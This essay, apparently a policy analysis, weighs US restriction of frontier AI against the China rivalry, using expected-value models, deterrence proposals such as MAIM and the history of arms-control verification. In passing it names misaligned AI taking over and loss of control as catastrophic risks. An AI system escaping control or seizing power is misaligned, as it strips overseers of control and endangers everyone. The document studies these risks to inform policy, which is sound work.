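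Counting future people affects v as well as the size of the disaster. Suppose Chinese domination lasted a thousand years, made life worthless throughout, and then ended. It would have ruined a thousandth of Huemer's million years, so v would be 0.999. Stopping unilaterally would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by as little as 0.07 percentage points. If the domination lasted forever, a longer future would not raise v, because the tyranny would take up all of it. For people who care about the distant future, how long a rival-led order would last can matter more than how bad it would be at first.

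Delay has drawbacks even if every country takes part, because safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both ordinary deaths and the risk of other catastrophes. Carlsmith uses an average annual death rate of 0.75 percent and assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance of some other catastrophe that could end civilization, such as an engineered pandemic. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for the first few years. But he criticizes advocates who want to hold back even when the risk is 1 percent or less without asking how quickly safety research is reducing it.

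### Whether permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction

Some people think v could be zero or negative. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential risk, alongside extinction. The profile adds that an endless dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.

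If v is negative, a rival-led order is worse than catastrophe, which is worth 0, and restraint stops making sense. Lowering the risk that a rival destroys the world only makes the rival-led order more likely. Someone who believes v is negative should therefore prefer a race that is certain to kill everyone to a rival's safe victory. Anyone who rejects that preference does not really believe v is negative.

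The Cold War anti-communist slogan for this attitude was "Better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Officials could do so without thinking that tyranny is worse than death. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent when both sides race and 10 percent when the rival proceeds alone, anyone with a v below 0.85 should prefer to race. An official who thinks Chinese leadership would be somewhat worse than American leadership might accept that gamble on behalf of everyone.

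The best argument for a negative v is that a permanent regime could inflict suffering on an enormous number of people who had no hope of escape. But most people who lived under Stalin or Mao wanted to go on living. Many of them lived to see something better, which people under a permanent tyranny would not, but their wish to live still counts because even a bad life can be worth having. For extinction to be preferable, a regime would probably have to cause more misery than ordinary dictatorships do.

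Permanence is also far from certain. The economist Bryan Caplan noted in a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. He asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. If they are short-lived by nature, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. On Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted this involved guesswork. His estimate is not specifically about China or AI.

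A person's v should be an average over the ways a rival-led order might turn out. If a Chinese lead has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent world tyranny worth −0.5, and an 80 percent chance of leading to something limited or temporary worth 0.95, the average is 0.66. Someone with these estimates thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction, but should still want the United States to stop in the first example above, where the threshold was 0.58.

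Fear of tyranny can also count against international restraint. Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could make totalitarianism more likely. Carlsmith has a similar worry about agreements that put all advanced AI development into one project. If mutual restraint had a 10 percent chance of ending in a permanent tyranny with zero value, the threshold in his example would rise from 0.11 to about 0.23. Mutual restraint would still be attractive over most of the range, but its designers would have good reason to avoid concentrating power.

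### Objections to putting numbers on this

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent risk partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They note that the typical estimate for extinction is around 5 percent. The surveyed researchers know how AI works, but none of them has a record of predicting events like this. The survey also did not cover the difference between r and c, which is the most important quantity for a unilateral halt.

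The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anybody can usefully define superintelligence if people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but their reply shows only that the risk could be substantial. It does not help in choosing between estimates of 2 percent and 60 percent, and whether the United States should restrict AI development depends on that choice.

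Uncertain numbers also make it easy to reach a conclusion one already wanted. An executive who hopes to keep building can choose a low v and a small risk, while a campaigner for a ban can choose a high v and a large risk. Refusing to use numbers does not avoid this problem. An official who says that the United States must win no matter what is implicitly assuming that v is very low or the risk is near zero. Writing the values down at least lets other people disagree with a particular one.

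The models also leave out things that could change the result. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing could start a war, for instance if one country thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Including that risk in r makes racing look worse. The models also treat each government as a single decision-maker, although an American president may care more about the next election than about a distant risk. Most let countries choose only once. A real government could slow down for a few months, watch what its rival did and speed up again if necessary, so it would risk less than a country that had to stop forever.

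Some people reject this kind of calculation on moral grounds. Carlsmith mentions that a developer might drop out of the race because it considers it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. On that view, it matters who causes a catastrophe, so showing that racing slightly improves the odds would not be enough to justify it. Others would refuse to weigh political freedom against a probability of catastrophe at all. But governments already make decisions like this about nuclear weapons, and both dangers remain even if people refuse to compare them.

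The value of v also depends on who chooses it. An American might set it at 0.4, and a Uyghur in exile at 0. Most people are neither American nor Chinese, and a catastrophe would kill them too. Someone in Brazil or Indonesia would live under another country's leadership either way and might choose 0.9. In the first unilateral example, the American and the Uyghur would want the United States to race, while the Brazilian would want it to stop.

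## How strategic assessments treat regime type and safety

American strategy documents take positions on how likely catastrophe is and how good or bad a Chinese-led order would be, though they rarely quantify either. Some treat China as the reason to develop AI quickly. Others argue that rushing is reckless for any country, because its rivals would have reason to stop it. Their recommendations range from removing rules on American developers to having those developers give up the pursuit of superintelligence.

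### Official documents that put the rival first

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report, published in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI. It described the competition as one of values as well as military power, and wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. But its distrust of authoritarian governments had limits, since it also wanted the United States to ask both countries to commit to human control over nuclear weapons. The commission worried about machines acting without orders, but mainly about unreliable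 weapons that could escalate a crisis, and it recommended more testing.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in November 2024, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every intellectual task. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a program. It also didn't estimate the chance that the United States would lose control of the result, which is a serious omission because AGI could outthink the people who own it. Congress did not create the program. In November 2025 Trump compared his Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is not an attempt to build AGI.

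The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, describes largely a contest for markets, data centers and technical standards, in which the country with the largest AI industry sets the rules for others. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". But the plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it proposes research on understanding and controlling models, along with government tests for national security risks. It treats unpredictability more as an obstacle to using AI, especially in the armed forces, than as a reason to slow down. In 2026 the administration added voluntary testing before release and the White House accord, but neither ties the speed of development to how well companies can control their models.

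These documents use "winning" in different senses. A country could recover from coming second in a contest for markets, but perhaps not from coming second in a race to AGI, if AGI is as powerful as advocates of that race believe.

### Deterrence between AI powers

Four years after his commission reported, Schmidt argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state rushing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals because it may be able to disarm them if it succeeds, and they will suffer along with it if it loses control of the AI. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished.

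Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires only that governments want to survive, so it applies to both democracies and dictatorships. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. If sabotage were easy enough, AI development would stall at a low level of capability even without an agreement. Each side would need to see what the other was building and be able to damage it.

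In such a standoff, China would enforce a limit on American developers whether or not Congress passed a law. They could continue ordinary AI work and would have to stop only projects that looked like a bid for dominance. Enforcement by a foreign government with hackers and missiles is much more dangerous than domestic licensing, though the arrangement may appeal to people who dislike regulation.

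Several RAND researchers doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in detail in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries with skilled hackers. AI could also help a laboratory find and fix its own weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, a country could carry out the threat only with missiles.

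AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's inventors admit, since satellites can photograph data centers but not new algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a building because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous model there. They also expect deterrence to weaken with time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. Deterrence could slow AI development for some years but probably not stop it permanently.

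Both governments would also have to believe the danger is real. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not notice that he has done something his rival considers worth fighting over. This is a practical problem because Trump has dismissed the warnings.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the urge to sabotage would therefore exist whether or not anyone recommended it, and that governments would do better to make it predictable. This is a good answer to people who think deterrence is too dangerous to encourage, but a weaker one to the RAND researchers, because a government that wants to sabotage a project may lack the means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, because an unrestrained race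 could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which danger is greater.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and examines what else follows from them. These are that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care most about their own survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and arrive too suddenly for rivals to match it or interfere.

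On these assumptions, racing makes war more likely. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China, the Chinese government would have reason to attack the American AI project while it still could. It might strike data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping that Washington would accept the loss rather than start a full nuclear war. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind in the race regularly ended up in military conflict.

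Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack an American superintelligence project, and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, which is hardly possible for something that needs enormous data centers. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't help much. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the project helps China keep up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

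Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard that is in general, but they argue that the belief in a decisive advantage makes the problem worse. A system that could defeat China's armed forces would also threaten the United States if it escaped control. A sudden leap in ability leaves researchers little time to discover that their old methods of control no longer work, and competition draws them away from safety work.

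Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because whoever controlled it could use it to stage the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A race would make such a coup more likely, because the work would have to be fast and secret. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that the United States would still be a democracy after winning the race.

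The arguments about war and loss of control conflict somewhat. China can attack in time only if it sees the advantage coming, but Americans are most likely to lose control if the leap takes everyone by surprise. Both could still happen, since China might notice a huge project years before anyone knew when it would succeed. More importantly, the argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American politicians want a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore strong against the proposed Manhattan Project but much weaker against the AI Action Plan's contest for markets.

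Experts disagree about whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects commissioned papers. In one of them, according to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to race.

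Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above about 11 percent, so an agreement could hold despite considerable suspicion. But that low threshold depends on the invented value of 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back.

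### More dangers and a smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then argue that two of these values are too high.

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing increases several risks at once:

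- misaligned AI could take over
- whoever controls an obedient AI could use it to seize power
- a rival could start a preventive war
- a series of smaller disruptions could bring down institutions that society depends on
- people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves.

Making AI obedient would remove only the danger of misaligned AI. If, for illustration, each of the five dangers had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19 percent. A technical breakthrough would therefore not make a race safe. Addressing the remaining dangers requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time however fast the technology moves.

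The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate others, and rivals can close the gap by stealing models. On a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the most capable governments, people in the field generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3.

These changes do less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, because the dangers of racing don't by themselves make restraint the better choice. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now equally good, at 3 each. If the rival races, racing is still better, by 1 to 0. Their case therefore also depends on claiming that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. Both claims are plausible, and any extra benefit from mutual restraint would break the tie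 in favor of restraint.

Their argument about safety research is more useful for deciding on particular restrictions. Borrowing a model from Carlsmith, they compare the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it could handle safely. Tests can show that a developer is about to build an AI it can't handle safely, but this helps little if the developer cannot stop. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a government that pays for them while refusing any rule that could delay a model is wasting a good part of its money. Faster development also makes safety research harder, since doubling the pace halves the time researchers have to study each generation before a stronger one replaces it.

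Supporters of faster development reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. This is partly true and is a reason not to stop too early, but it doesn't justify moving on to the next model before anyone has learned much from the current one.

In "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" (October 2026), Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for the United States: losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over data centers that seem harmless. They worry more about miscalculation. Governments can count missiles but cannot reliably measure AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a crisis over Taiwan, each believing it would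 win.

Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and use part of it for safety. The plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, that Washington could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules, and that an American government in that position would care about safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the present administration does.

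They also don't think that China is clearly racing. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that Americans had created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. This is a warning against causing a race by announcing one, but it relies on what China says and does in public. A secret program might look the same from outside as no program, at least for a while.

The most practical proposal in these assessments is for the United States to share methods for controlling AI with China, which it could do without an agreement with Beijing. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans. Sharing methods for controlling AI could likewise benefit both countries, although some of them might also make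 a rival's AI more useful.

### The danger of coming second

Supporters of racing can reply that these papers mostly compare a race with mutual restraint, when the real choice may be between racing and coming second. Katzke and Futerman give a good example themselves. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as extinction however that turns out. Building then carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent risk, so a government that puts its own survival first will build.

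The example leaves out the other dangers Katzke and Futerman describe. If building also carried an independent 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent and waiting would be safer. Waiting would be safer too if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. The result also depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Arthur Compton, a leading Manhattan Project physicist, disagreed with that kind of judgment. Discussing the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

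Tan gives a more formal reason to fear coming second, by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if the enemy retaliates, and I the cost of attacking. The attack pays only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If attacking takes negligible resources, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation, or 99 times if the chance is 1 percent. Each side can therefore wait in reasonable safety. Waiting is not safe in Tan's model of the AI race, because a leader that succeeds dominates the follower, which cannot strike back, and a leader that loses control ruins them both.

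Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer that a follower can sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds, but their critics dispute whether sabotage would work. If it would not, the follower is in serious trouble. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They are right, but a government could reasonably think that its rival will probably race, and it would need advice for that case too.

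Like premise 4, the fear of coming second is mainly a reason to avoid a complete unilateral stop, whereas most of these papers recommend safety work, lighter rules or mutual limits. The fear also rests on the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which is the same assumption that makes a race so dangerous. It is inconsistent to expect a decisive advantage when arguing for speed and a gradual one when discussing the risks.

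### How the assessments compare

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that rely on AI. A country's net gain from AI would then be the benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, managing risk is part of competing, so even an official who cares only about beating China has a reason to accept some rules.

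The table compares the documents that take the clearest positions.

| Assessment | Does regime type decide the matter? | Does loss of control count? | What follows for American restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Largely, since it sees a contest of values | Mainly as unreliable military systems | More testing and spending, but no ban on autonomous weapons |
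| U.S.-China commission (2024) | Rivalry with China decides it | Not in its main recommendation | Race to AGI |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Rivalry matters more than regime | As unpredictability that research should reduce | Fewer rules, with some security testing |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | No, any state would fear a rival's dominance | Yes, as a reason for sabotage | No bid for superintelligence, but ordinary AI can continue |
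| Katzke and Futerman | No, an American victory could also end democracy | Yes, as one of three dangers | A mutual limit on superintelligence projects |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | No, they argue from national self-interest | Yes, among five catastrophic risks | Safety rules and cooperation, perhaps with deterrence |
| Rendall and colleagues | No, both countries face the same danger | Yes, as potentially the worst danger | Safety work, alone and with China |

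Loss of control gets the least weight in the documents that focus most on the rival. This does not prove that one causes the other, because the 2021 commission wrote before most officials had heard of the problem, and scholars who study catastrophic risk are more likely to write papers about it. But an assessment that leaves out loss of control, the main risk of developing AI quickly, will naturally recommend developing it quickly.

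### Competition and caution

People can agree about China's record and the size of the American lead and still want opposite policies. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, explains this with two frames for advanced AI. The "competition" frame focuses on which governments and companies get it first, while the "caution" frame focuses on whether anyone builds it too fast or recklessly. Somebody who thinks mainly about competition may want more money for American laboratories and a tougher policy toward China. Somebody who thinks mainly about caution could see both as harmful, because they make a race more likely and cooperation harder.

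Strategists disagree about how much weight each frame deserves, and the answer depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI do what people intend. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI will probably be able to use it, so it matters a great deal who builds it. If it is very hard, a careless democracy and a careless dictatorship could both lose control, and their form of government would hardly matter afterward. *How to make the best of the most important century?* cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5 percent chance that such failures would drastically worsen the future, and others saw more than a 95 percent chance.

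Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, because they enjoy helping the good side win, tend to be too sure which side that is, and can make money by building AI faster. Loss of control, he thought, is more abstract and sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to be suspicious of how easily the argument about China persuades people, but they do not show that it is wrong. Researchers who have spent their careers on catastrophic risk may have the opposite bias.

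The frames do not always lead to different policies. Karnofsky noted that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it could slow down later with a safe lead. Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 relies on a similar idea. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tries to move the polarized debate toward concrete plans, including security arrangements that would keep competing countries reasonably stable.

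Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he disputed that the AGI race is a coordination failure, in which everyone would prefer to stop but nobody trusts the others to. If some competitors want to race anyway, the trust dilemma is too optimistic a description of the problem. Reassurance alone would not stop them, so an agreement would also have to make racing less attractive.

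## Whether an agreement with an authoritarian rival could hold

If the United States and China both limited frontier AI, neither would have to choose between racing and letting the other win. If their situation is a stag hunt, each country does best when both hold back, and each should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. In the final version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country, racing alone 3, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. The numbers are invented, but many Americans would put the chance that an authoritarian government keeps its word below one in three.

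### Why a closed state can cheat unseen

In a democracy, a large secret program needs money from a legislature and silence from thousands of employees, any of whom might talk to a reporter. Opposition politicians would also gain by exposing it. An authoritarian government can jail employees who talk and close newspapers that publish what they say. A treaty could therefore give China much more protection than the United States, because Beijing could learn a good deal about American compliance from the American press, while Washington would need spies or inspectors to check Chinese compliance.

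The Soviet Union's biological weapons program is the strongest example of an authoritarian rival breaking an arms agreement. The Soviet Union kept the program going after Nixon ended the American one in 1969 and ordered its stocks destroyed, and after both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans countries from developing, making or storing such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

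Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and used it to enlarge its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people by the 1980s. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the program in 1992.

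The Central Intelligence Agency also broke the rules, though on a tiny scale, by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. A Senate committee made this public in 1975. The contrast supports the view that open societies expose cheating sooner.

But Nixon's decision did not reassure the Soviets either. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before moving to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed a word of the announcement. With no inspections, Soviet officials could assume that the Americans were cheating and feel justified in doing the same. The case is good evidence against trusting a closed state to keep an agreement without inspections, but weaker evidence about whether it would keep one that allowed them.

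### Treaties that authoritarian states kept

The Soviet Union mostly kept its nuclear agreements with the United States, which included ways to check compliance. The 1972 treaties limited missile launchers and missile defenses and barred each country from interfering with the other's spy satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down.

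The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while the other side's inspectors watched. But the Soviet Union accepted these inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already loosening censorship and party control, and a more repressive leader might have refused them. The treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, and in the following years Russia secretly developed and tested a missile that the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in 2019.

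Democracies also abandon agreements, though usually openly. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a later president would keep an American promise on AI.

Research on treaties shows that democracies have at most a modest advantage in keeping agreements. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their alliances in wartime. A year later Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to fight for an ally that called on them, perhaps because voters and governments change their minds. Beth Simmons studied governments' promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency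 payments. She found in 2000 that governments with a strong rule of law kept the promise more often, but that democracy by itself brought no such advantage. China would score poorly on Simmons's measure, since the Communist Party controls its courts. But alliances and currency rules differ a lot from arms control, where a government may think its survival depends on cheating.

This record suggests that regime type has more effect on how easily outsiders can detect cheating than on whether a government will ever keep an agreement. If the rival accepts inspections, they can reveal much of what journalists and opposition parties would expose in a democracy.

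### When inspection exposes too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why governments so often refuse inspections, even when both sides would save money by disarming. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn where its weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would reassure the rival without endangering the inspected state, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

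Iraq shows that inspections can break down even when a state has little to hide. It secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors, in part because what they learned could help an attacker. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq, including sites that inspectors had visited.

Authoritarian rule can make a deal harder. An authoritarian state has no free press to reveal what it is doing, so the other side needs more inspection, but the regime can tolerate less because it has more secrets at home. Democracies also have things to protect. In 1987 the Reagan administration demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site in the Soviet Union at short notice. When Moscow said it was willing, American officials backed away, since they would have had to open their own secret sites in return. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add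 inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing American defense work and drug companies' trade secrets.

AI is a difficult case on this theory. Inspectors can count missile silos without learning anything about the rest of the economy, because silos have no civilian use. But a data center might both serve customers and train a military model, and inspectors would have to look at the work itself to tell the difference. Frontier AI closely fits the description in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), where Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that governments find it hardest to control technologies that look the same in military and civilian hands and are spread through both sectors.

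### What outsiders could check

Governments could monitor compute better than any other part of AI development. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips. A data center that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, so a government cannot easily hide one from satellites. The table shows how compliance gets harder to check as a treaty goes from limiting buildings to limiting ideas.

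| What a treaty might limit | How the rival could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large new data centers | Satellite images, power use and visits | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Numbers of advanced chips | Manufacturers' sales records and counts on site | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
| The size of a training run | Logs, or devices built into the chips | Train in a data center it has not declared |
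| Research on better algorithms | Hardly at all from outside | Put a small team to work in secret |

The last row could undo the others, because better algorithms would let a secret project catch up with a paused leader. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 27 months. At the same rate, Carlsmith calculates, a project with 1 percent would take about four and a half years.

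Whether this ruins a treaty depends on how quickly inspectors find such projects. If they had a 20 percent chance each year of finding the smaller one, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding it before it caught up. The larger project would catch up sooner, but its many chips would make it easier to spot. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance each year of finding it, their chance of finding it in time would be nearly 80 percent. At Epoch AI's faster estimate of a sixfold improvement each year, the smaller project would catch up in only about 31 months, and the chance of finding it in time would fall to 44 percent.

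These odds might deter a government that expected a severe punishment, but they would not satisfy anyone who believed that a single successful cheat would rule the world. Chemical weapons inspections had a similar limit. In 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed the roughly 40,000 tons it had declared. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in an attempt to kill a former spy in Salisbury, England. Inspections had removed the stockpile, which mattered for war, but not a secret supply small enough to fit in a perfume bottle. A secret AI project could matter far more than a secret supply of nerve agent, if it needed few enough chips to stay hidden.

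Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could design limits on compute that would keep dangerous systems from being built for at least a few years, and perhaps longer. The limits would have to become stricter as algorithms improved, especially if AI systems sped up the research. He is much less hopeful about a halt lasting decades. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms, governments would need surveillance that he calls extremely scary. People who support restriction partly because they fear AI-powered tyranny should be reluctant to accept it.

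A treaty also needs a way to respond if a government openly defects and expels the inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admit that few people have worked out anything stronger. Carlsmith raises the possibility of building approved data centers where the other side could attack them if the agreement broke down. That would make cheating riskier, but it would also give each country targets to attack in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

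The United States has one peaceful penalty ready, which is to stop selling chips, but that penalty may be getting weaker. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips that licenses allow them to buy, as they try to build up their own supply.

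### Approving new systems without giving them away

A treaty that only stopped development would be the easiest to write. But Carlsmith thinks it would attract fewer countries and waste some of the time it gained, because researchers would have no agreed way to move ahead once they had made a system safe. He prefers rules that let a developer move to each new level of capability after showing that the step is safe enough.

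Checking a company's claims is fairly simple within one country. The company gives a regulator its evidence, including trade secrets, and the regulator's staff judge it without sharing it with competitors. The Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't build aircraft, certifies them in much this way.

If an international body ran the inspections and its staff included Chinese experts, or people who might secretly work for China, American officials would assume that whatever an American laboratory showed its inspectors would soon reach Beijing. They would also suspect that China had an undeclared project ready to use it. Each approval could then shorten the time the treaty was supposed to gain. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the secrets inspectors would need to see would also help the rival catch up.

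If the two governments agreed to share everything, the country that is ahead would lose the most. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, and China would keep what it had learned even if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find this very hard to accept. He mentions neutral evaluators and AI-assisted checking as possible alternatives but does not claim that either is ready.

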